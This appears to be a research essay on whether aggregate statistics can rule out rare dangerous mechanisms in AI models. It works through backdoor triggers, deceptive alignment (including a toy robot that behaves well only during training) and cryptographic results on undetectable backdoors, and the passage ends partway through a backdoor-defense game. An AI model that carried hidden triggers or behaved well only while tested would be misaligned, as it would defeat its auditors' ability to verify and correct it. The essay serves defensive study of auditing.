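# Can summaries of a model's internals rule out rare dangerous mechanisms?

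## The question and the terms it needs

Developers and auditors often describe an AI model with summaries over many inputs, such as its failure rate on a test set, the averages of its internal values, or a detector's score. Some of the failures that worry them most would occur on almost no inputs. The question is whether these summaries can rule out such rare failures.

Suppose a developer runs a coding assistant on a million test prompts, and it writes safe code every time. The assistant would also insert a security flaw whenever a request contained a certain phrase, such as the internal name of one company's payment system. None of the test prompts contains that phrase. The developer records the numbers that the assistant computes internally on each prompt, averages them and publishes the averages. What can a reader learn about the phrase from those averages?

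If the flaw-inserting part of the model contributes exactly zero when the phrase is absent, a clean copy of the model without that part would have exactly the same averages, so a reader couldn't use them to tell the two apart. Suppose instead that the phrase appears in one of the million prompts, and that one internal number, which normally scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, jumps to 50 on that prompt. Anyone checking the prompts one by one would notice the 50, but it moves the average by only 50 divided by a million, or 0.00005. Chance alone moves an average of this kind by about 0.001, twenty times as much.

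The flaw-inserting part is an example of a rare mechanism, a part of a model's computation that causes harm but is active on only a very small share of inputs. The phrase is its trigger. Researchers have deliberately trained models much like this one, called sleeper agents. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the research non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a similar example of an engineering assistant that is generally safe but must never propose something like a doomsday device.

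The averages may still be useful. Some part of the model has to check each prompt for the phrase, and the checking may leave a difference in weights, activations or outputs even when the phrase is absent. Such a difference is an off-trigger trace. Whether summaries can rule out rare mechanisms depends heavily on whether those mechanisms leave traces, and on whether an auditor could recognise one without a clean copy of the model for comparison.

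### Inside the model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of learned parameters that implement an algorithm, which takes in data and transforms the network's internal activations in a series of steps to produce an output. A layer is one of these steps. Training sets the parameters, also called weights, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input.

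In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the text first becomes a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out how that list grows. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule for each layer is:

activations after layer k = activations after layer k−1 + attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k

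The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (a small network) transforms the list at each token separately. Each block adds its result to one running total. A rare mechanism is then a set of additions that come to zero, or close to it, on nearly every input.

A failure rate is always relative to an input distribution, the stated source from which someone draws test or deployment inputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the general form. For a model M, an input distribution D and a check C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, the failure rate is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. The check can itself be a model. ARC's example defines "M writes buggy code" precisely by asking GPT-4 whether the code in M's output contains bugs and counting every response that ends in YES.

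The failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so it can change even when the weights don't. The coding assistant has a failure rate of 0 on the developer's test prompts, but the rate may be close to 1 for the engineers who maintain that payment system. In ARC's analysis, even a red team, a group that hunts for inputs on which a model misbehaves, counts as an input distribution. Its search has some probability of finding a catastrophic input, and that probability may be above zero even if the team has never found one.

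Evidence also differs by how much access the auditor had to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would change the result) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as access to some activations but not to the weights.

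White-box access alone does not settle whether a model contains a rare dangerous mechanism. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. They mean methods that trace how a model produces a behaviour. Computing an average of activations requires white-box or grey-box access, but the result still depends on which prompts the developer ran, just as a failure rate does. By contrast, the weights contain the mechanism whether or not anybody has ever typed the trigger.

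An aggregate view is any summary of activations or behaviour over many inputs. Five are common:

- The failure rate is the share of test inputs on which the check finds a bad output.
- The mean and covariance of activations are the average of each internal number at some layer, together with a table of how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together.
- Clusters are groups of inputs whose activations lie close to one another; the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites a method, Activation Clustering, that tries to isolate tampered training examples in a cluster of their own.
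- A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in the space of activations, usually from a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and each direction is meant to stand for a concept the model uses.
- Average probe accuracy is the share of labelled examples that a probe gets right, a probe being a simple classifier that reads some property of one input's processing from the activations.

How much a summary leaves out depends on its form. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, has no parameters besides a mean and a covariance, so an auditor who models a layer as Gaussian keeps those and discards the rest. Feature dictionaries keep far more, but they must be learned from data, and ARC warns that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the data will probably contain none. An operator can also apply probes and dictionaries to a single request as it arrives, instead of using them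 in aggregate. A probe's average score and its score on the current request are separate evidence, and people easily confuse the two.

### Three kinds of rarity

The coding assistant fails on a rare input. The phrase hardly ever turns up, and when it does the flaw follows every time.

A common input can also lead to a rare output. Language models normally pick each token at random, using probabilities the network computes, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and harmful instructions another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) separate two axes of safety evaluation, the distribution of inputs that elicit harm and the distribution of outputs for any one query. They criticize existing evaluations for concentrating on inputs and sampling only one or a few outputs for each. If a model answers a million queries a day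 and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) formalizes the same complaint by defining a prompt's harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations within a set number of tokens. A single refusal shows only that one continuation was safe. If the operator makes the model always choose its most probable token, each prompt has exactly one output, so rare outputs in this sense disappear, but rare inputs remain.

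There can also be a rare combination of internal conditions that are each unremarkable alone. ARC imagines a check that flags an action as catastrophic only if its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose a separate feature of the model drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling will in practice never find this combination, but each feature is active often enough to observe, and a decent feature dictionary might list all 20.

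That figure depends entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If the 20 features always came on together, the rate would be one in a hundred. A covariance table would show a link that simple, but it records only pairs, and larger groups can coincide far more often than independence predicts even when every pair looks unrelated.

One failure can fit more than one of these descriptions, because a rare combination describes the inside of the model, while the other two describe what an outsider could observe. For example, a trigger phrase made of everyday words is a rare input, and inside the model it may activate a rare combination of detectors for those words.

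A backdoor is a rare mechanism that someone deliberately put into a model, with a trigger they know. In the early image attacks that NIST describes, the attacker adds a small patch to some training pictures and changes their labels, and the trained classifier then assigns any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. The trigger is usually rare among a tester's inputs, but anyone who knows it can use it as often as they like.

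Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training because it is in training, but would act otherwise given a good opportunity. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which considers a trained model that pursues a different objective from the one its training rewards. The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective has to extend beyond the next update to its weights. The model has to represent that training selects for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

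A toy example in the paper shows why behaving well in training would then serve a model's own objective. A robot runs five times on a small grid, and only the first two runs are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out in a note that the "alignment" in the term means agreement with the training objective, which need not match what people want.

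ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model. "Defection triggers", inputs with clues that the model has left its training environment, replace the secret phrase. Deceptive alignment is therefore also mostly a problem of rare inputs, at least relative to the test set. But the mechanism comes from ordinary training, without an adversary, and nobody has a list of triggers. ARC adds that the trigger depends on the model's own careful reasoning. This suggests that the model draws its conclusion from many clues, each harmless by itself, whose combination is rare inside the model. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act badly during a test. ARC places some hope in those mistakes because they would raise the model's failure rate above a benign model's, though nobody can currently measure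 rates that small.

Accidental failures can take all three forms, but the typical ones are probably rare outputs and unlucky combinations, which have no single trigger to look for. ARC argues that truly catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance. That is plausible for a doomsday device but much less so for a coding assistant, where one missing check in a program can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

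### What "ruled out" can mean

On the strongest reading, ruling out rare dangerous mechanisms means claiming that none exists anywhere in the model. This absence claim is about the weights and covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. ARC calls the corresponding task static detection, which means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without reference to any particular input. The claim has to be about mechanisms because an absence claim about harmful outputs would be false of nearly every language model. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token, and therefore every harmful text, a probability above zero.

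A rate claim is a weaker claim that, for x drawn from D, the probability of C(M(x)) = 1 is below some number, such as one in a million. Anyone making the claim has to state the distribution, the check and the number, and the claim no longer applies when the distribution changes.

A rate claim can in principle come close to an absence claim. To catch deceptive alignment, ARC suggests an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input that could occur in deployment. Suppose each such input has probability at least p. A single input that always led to catastrophe would make the failure rate at least p, so a proof that the rate is below p would rule out every such input. But p can be extremely small. If D is uniform over 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000, each string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴.

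The remaining reading is a per-input claim that the request the model is processing now is not setting off a rare mechanism. ARC calls the task of establishing this "dynamic detection." The claim leaves open whether the model has a backdoor, but an operator who could establish it for each request in time to intervene would not need to know. A per-input claim doesn't follow from a rate claim. The coding assistant's failure rate over all its users may be one in a billion, but a request from someone who knows the phrase could still trigger a failure.

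"We found no evidence of a backdoor" describes the result of a search and is not itself one of these claims. It supports one of them only when combined with an argument about what the search would have found if there had been a backdoor.

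## What samples can say about events they do not contain

A tester who sees no failures has still learned something about the failure rate. Suppose the coding assistant fails with probability p on each prompt from some input distribution, and the tester draws n prompts independently. All n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would be a surprise, so the usual convention is to reject every p that gives a clean run a probability below 5%. The highest rate that survives solves

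(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise read a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. The paper takes the rule from the statistician Hanley and applies it when n is above 30.

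After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. This much traffic is realistic, since ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The true number of failures may be zero, but a million tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day at a billion queries a day would take about 3 billion clean tests.

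The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that the rate is below the bound, we would also have to say how plausible the different rates were before the test, and the answer might not be 95%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the check catches every failure. Suppose the developer made the million prompts by writing 1,000 templates and filling each with 1,000 different file names. If failure depends only on the template, the million prompts count as only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. If the check recognises only half of all security flaws, the rate of *detected* flaws is p/2, so the bound on p doubles to 6/n. If the check can't recognise the flaw at all, clean tests give no bound, however many there are.

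### A limit on every sampled summary

Activations give an auditor much more detail than a pass or fail for each prompt, but that detail may not help if the sample contains no trigger.

Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one have exactly the same activations and outputs on every input without the trigger, and a random input contains the trigger with probability ε. An auditor receives one of the two models, runs it on n random inputs, records everything, and applies a test that may raise an alarm. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm on the clean model, and its power is the probability of an alarm on the backdoored one.

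Now imagine running both models on the same n inputs, with the same random numbers wherever a model or the test uses any. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, no input contains the trigger. The two records are then identical to the last digit, and so are the test's answers. The answers can differ only if at least one input contains the trigger, which gives

power − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a million inputs and a trigger that appears in one input in a billion, the right-hand side is about 0.001. So a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models would catch at most 5.1% of backdoored ones, hardly better than flagging 5% of models at random.

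The derivation doesn't rely on averages, so the limit applies equally to a covariance table, a feature dictionary or the complete raw record. It also makes no assumption about what happens when the trigger appears. Statisticians study a general version of this problem, which *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) writes as a choice between a distribution F and a mixture (1 − ε)F + εG. The auditor needs at least one draw from G to detect the mixture, even if G is so different from F that one draw would be enough.

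| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that a million inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3 billion |

The last column is the rule of three again, with n = 3/ε.

### What averaging loses

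Even when a sample contains a trigger, an average can hide it, as with the single activation of 50 in the coding assistant example. More inputs help, but slowly. Suppose the trigger appears on one input in a million and moves one activation by 20 standard deviations. The average of that activation then shifts by 20 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ of a standard deviation. The sampling error of an average over n inputs is 1/√n standard deviations. The two are equal when

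n = 1/(2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 billion

Even then the shift is no larger than the typical error, and an auditor would need nine times as many inputs for the shift to be three times the error. By contrast, 3 million inputs have a 95% chance of containing a trigger. If the activation otherwise follows a bell curve, its largest value among 3 million inputs would normally be between 5 and 6 standard deviations from the mean, so a value near 20 would be obvious to anyone who checked the most extreme values.

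The gap widens as triggers get rarer, because the number of inputs needed grows as 1/ε² for the average but only as 1/ε for an outlier check. The variance in a covariance table is a much better place to look for this trigger than the mean, because squaring gives extreme values more weight. The trigger raises the activation's variance by 400 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.04%, which for a bell curve equals the sampling error at about 12.5 million inputs. If a check never flags a harmless output, a count of failures doesn't dilute a rare event at all, because a single failure changes the count from zero to one.

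A smaller shift would be harder to see in any one value. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* analyses this case for bell-curve noise. Its test, higher criticism, checks for more large values than chance would produce, rather than relying on the largest one. In the limit of large samples, it works wherever any test can, including some cases where a test of the largest value fails.

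All of this assumes that the auditor knows how often harmless inputs produce extreme activations. Real activations are heavy-tailed, so harmless inputs produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve would predict. If one harmless input in 10,000 also moved the activation by 20 standard deviations, a sample of 3 million would contain about 300 harmless outliers and perhaps three triggers. An outlier alone would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor, and the auditor would have to investigate each one. The outliers would still be more useful than an average, because they would include the trigger inputs themselves.

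### Ways round the limit

The detection limit holds only when the two models match exactly on inputs without the trigger, the auditor draws inputs at random, and the test uses only the record of those inputs. An auditor can do better if any of these conditions does not hold.

If a backdoor leaves a trace on inputs without its trigger, the model no longer exactly matches a clean one on those inputs. Even a faint trace can be easy to measure because it is present on every input. For example, if the backdoor always shifts an activation by 0.01 standard deviations, the average over a million inputs moves by ten times its standard error. The auditor still needs to know what the average would be without the backdoor, which usually requires a clean copy of the model. Some experiments with sleeper agents have found such traces, but a rare mechanism need not leave one.

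Directed search replaces random inputs with ones that seem likely to cause failure. A search of 30,000 tries will probably find the trigger if it raises the trigger's share of test inputs from one in a billion to one in 10,000. The search needs guidance, such as an internal signal that grows as the input gets closer to the trigger. A backdoor that reacts only to the complete trigger phrase may give no such signal. Some researchers try to forecast rare failures from near misses in ordinary tests, which requires that near misses exist and resemble the failure.

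An auditor can also read the weights, though cryptographic constructions show that finding the mechanism there can be computationally infeasible. Finally, the auditor may have prior knowledge about how the developer built the model, who could have altered it, or how similar models turned out. Engineers have debated for decades how much of a safety claim can depend on such knowledge.

### The argument from software reliability

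Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures in civil airliners to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software met such a requirement. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate, and begin with an observer who treats all rates as equally plausible. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

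t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer should give even odds of another 1,000. To give even odds of 10⁹ clean hours, the observer would need to have already seen 10⁹ clean hours, which is more than 100,000 years. With prompts in place of hours, the same formula gives a model that has passed a million tests without failing about a 0.1% chance of handling a billion queries without failing. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because an engineer normally knows something about the program.

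Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with classical statistics. They consider a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

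Language models differ from flight computers here because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three billion prompts is little more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, add that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They say other doubts then matter more, particularly whether the check that judges each output is completely trustworthy. That doubt is serious for a language model, because a check that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms in 3 billion tests, and someone would have to examine them without dismissing a real failure.

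Testing and repairing a program brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Very rare failures are evidently normal in complex software, even without an attacker.

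A repair may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in a repaired program has to come from another long run without failure. Developers who retrain a language model after each failure have the same problem, and it is probably worse for them because retraining can change behaviour in cases very different from the one they meant to fix.

### How much a prior can contribute

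A Bayesian would reply that assessors always know something about a system before they test it. They can state how probable different failure rates were before the test (the prior) and update those probabilities on the results. When the test finds no failures, the prior strongly affects the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that even priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. After n clean tests, the average failure rate is about 1/n under a uniform prior and about half that under the Jeffreys prior, which is also standard. With a million clean tests and a billion queries a day, that means 1,000 or 500 expected failures a day. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting real knowledge into the prior openly rather than trying to look cautious.

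Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show what such knowledge is worth. They ask how many miles without a death a self-driving car must cover to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Classical statistics gives 275 million miles, which is the rule of three. Their own method asks the assessor for one judgement, a probability θ that the car has already met a stricter engineering goal, in this case a rate 100 times better than human drivers. It then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that judgement. This prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal g and the rest just above the bound b that the assessor wants to establish. After n clean miles, the odds that the rate is below b are approximately

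[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^(n(b − g))

95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1, so testing has to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. By the same formula, a 90% prior that a language model's failure rate is below 10⁻¹¹ would reduce the tests needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ from 3 billion to about 750 million.

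No amount of testing supports a bound stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the rate is any lower. The strong prior also needs a justification. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They say that engineers lack the ability to prove the design of the machine-learned parts correct. A developer's record is also weak support for a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give a probability of only 90%, and for hidden backdoors the developer doesn't know whether the first eight attempts succeeded.

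A prior can also concern the absence of faults rather than their rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, separate the probability P that a program has no dangerous fault from the probability q that it fails on a given use if it does have one. Its chance of surviving n independent uses is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the program is used, while P stays the same. If inspection and proof justify 99% confidence that the program is free of faults, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long anyone uses it. A claim that faults are absent, even when held with less than certainty, can therefore support a claim about the failure rate that no feasible test could establish. For current language models, no method yet justifies putting P anywhere near 99%.

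Rushby and colleagues also suggest that confidence can grow in stages. If a small fleet of aircraft flies for six months without failures, that record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. Staged releases of AI models work similarly. But each stage supports confidence in the next only if the inputs are similar in both. A backdoor triggered by a certain date would stay inactive in every stage before that date, and a deceptively aligned model might wait to act until it had enough access to succeed.

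Dependence between tests can undo even these modest gains. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that ignoring slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor who allows for correlation must eventually become *less* confident as tests without failures accumulate. A plausible explanation is that a very long run without failures could mean either that the program is reliable or that the tests keep repeating each other, and the most cautious prior favors repetition.

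A developer also can't reuse one "conservative" prior for every safety claim, because the worst-case prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m uses without failing. The prior that produces this probability differs from the one that is worst for a bound on the failure rate.

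### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

The arguments so far concern inputs that an auditor samples from a finished model. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, instead consider training data that an attacker may have altered. The attacker acts with probability one half. If the attacker acts, each of the N training examples comes from an altered distribution with probability γ, and otherwise from the clean one. The developer trains a model by a standard method. A detector receives the model's weights and additional clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker acted. Guessing gives an error of one half. A successful detector must keep its error below a chosen level α for every pair of clean and altered distributions that the problem allows.

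Their starting lemma closely resembles the detection limit for sampled inputs. Even a detector that sees the whole training set and knows both distributions has an error of at least ½ − ½γN, where γN is the expected number of altered examples. The detector therefore can't do much better than chance if the training set probably contains no altered examples. The lemma does not limit detection once an attacker has altered a few examples, as a working attack normally requires.

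The main result is about a detector that doesn't know the attack. Pichler and colleagues give it the full training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. They require the clean and altered distributions to be very different, with a total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event) of at least 1 − β. If the number of possible training examples is infinite, the worst-case error is still one half. If the number is a finite K, the detector needs a training set of roughly

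N ≥ √(βK × ln(1/(2α)))

The proof uses a hard case in which clean examples are uniform over all K possibilities. The attacker secretly picks about βK of these possibilities at random and draws altered examples only from that smaller pool. Nobody can distinguish the altered examples from clean ones until some begin to repeat, and repeats become likely only when N is around the square root of the pool's size, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and about 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census data. It is as low as about ten only for tiny tables like Iris, a set of flower measurements.

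This result also applies to detectors that read the weights. A detector with the training set could train a model itself and apply any method that works on weights, so an attack that can't be detected from the training set can't be detected from the weights either.

But the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The detector must work against every allowed attack without knowing anything about the attacker. Clean and altered data must also overlap. If β = 0, clean data could never contain the altered examples, and the bound disappears. Under the theorem's definition, the altered data doesn't have to make the model misbehave. In the proof's hard case, every altered example could have appeared in clean data, so the resulting model may have no harmful trigger. The theorem is therefore better evidence against a universal detector of tampering than against finding harmful backdoors.

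A toy example in the same paper does include a change in behaviour. The data are points in a plane with two labels, and the detector projects them onto a fixed line and compares the resulting distribution with the clean one. Knowing this line is enough for an attacker to move points and reverse their labels without changing the projected distribution. When the attacker can replace half of the 150 training examples, the detector's test gives a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm, even though the trained classifier's decision boundary has moved.

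Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough, because a detector can compare how often each one occurs with how often it should. The number of training examples that guarantees success grows with rarity as 1/γ², as it does for the average activation. They stress that detection can work in specific scenarios, and argue that designers should state which attacks they assume. They observe that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. Without that rate, a high detection score is hard to interpret, since a detector that always raises an alarm would score 100%.

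### Triggers outside the test distribution

Every bound derived from sampled inputs applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of operational use, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

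Test results can be partially corrected for the difference between testing and deployment if no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing. The deployment failure rate is then at most w times the test failure rate, so n tests without a failure give a bound of 3w/n. With w = 50 and a million such tests, the bound is 150 failures per million queries, or up to 150,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day.

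If the tests never contain the trigger, the share ε is zero under the test distribution, so no finite w exists and the detection limit is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for any n. The coding assistant's developer may not know about the payment system whose name is the trigger. Other triggers, such as a news event or the name of a future product, may not exist yet at the time of testing. The developer could add random strings to the tests so that every short phrase has some chance of appearing. But a particular string of 20 tokens would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ per test, and a million tests would raise the detection limit only to about 10⁻⁸⁸.

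A failure that never appears in testing can still happen often in deployment. If one real request in 1,000 has some feature that the test distribution never produces, the model could fail on all of those requests and still pass every test. At a billion requests a day, that would be a million failures a day.

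## Proofs about hidden backdoors

An auditor who reads a model's weights doesn't have to rely only on sampled inputs. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no feasible test of the weights would reveal. Other proofs show that a defender can sometimes counter backdoors, mostly by checking one input at a time instead of the whole model.

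### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

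The formal definition compares an honest and a dishonest training procedure. Both turn data into a model, but the dishonest one also produces a key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input so that the model gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can identify which procedure produced a model noticeably more reliably than random guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability applies to tests that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability applies to tests that also get the architecture and every weight.

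For the models it covers, white-box undetectability rules out any efficient general method of showing that a backdoor is absent. Suppose an efficient method certifies honest models with probability a and backdoored models with probability b. No efficient test can reliably distinguish the two kinds of model, and the method is itself such a test, so a and b must be almost equal. If the method almost never certifies a backdoored model, it almost never certifies an honest one either.

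A claim about a model's failure rate can be true even if the model has a backdoor. If the backdoored model made noticeably more mistakes on ordinary applications, a simple accuracy test would expose it, so the altered applications must be extremely rare among ordinary ones. The bank's estimate of the failure rate would be right even though the firm's customers would get a loan every time.

### Which models the theorems cover

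Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability in three settings:

| Models covered | What the auditor sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers from any training procedure | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

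A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all modern cryptography relies on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The planted clique problem is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random network. Random Fourier features and random ReLU units are two ways of building a network with a first layer of random numbers. Training adjusts only the layer after it.

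The black-box theorem covers every classifier, but its proof does not try to hide the backdoor from an auditor who can read the weights. Such an auditor might notice that the model contains a suspicious part. However, without the key, no efficient procedure could find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The auditor could have good reason to reject a claim that the model has no backdoor and still be unable to produce one example of the harm. A failed search for triggers would therefore be weak evidence of safety, even if the search used the weights.

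Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

The white-box theorems are much stronger but cover only simple networks, whereas language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to deeper networks and language models. This technique rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and the honest models in this result must contain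 obfuscated programs too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) deals with multi-layer classifiers that are already trained.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove the limit on the auditor's computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses n numbers into m and stays fixed during training, whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. The total variation distance between the weight distributions of backdoored and honest models is then about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that distance is about 0.1, so any test would flag backdoored models at most about 10 percentage points more often than honest ones, however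 long it ran.

This backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs for which the model produces almost the same output. Such a pair could, for example, help someone get a forbidden item past a filter. Because backdoored and honest weights are so similar, honest models must nearly always have such pairs too. Only the dishonest developer knows some of them, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find one efficiently. Claiming that one of these models has no such pairs would therefore nearly always be false, even if the developer were honest, and the weights contain almost no information about whether anyone knows a pair.

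Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 theorem based on lattice problems. They point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs at least as powerful as the key holder's. So the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the key holder no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

### A game in which the defender sees the input

Since a defender may have no way to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, who did the work at ARC, ask for less. Their defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This is the per-input claim. They define success with a game:

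1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an input distribution D and a clean function f from some class of functions. Each function labels every input 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
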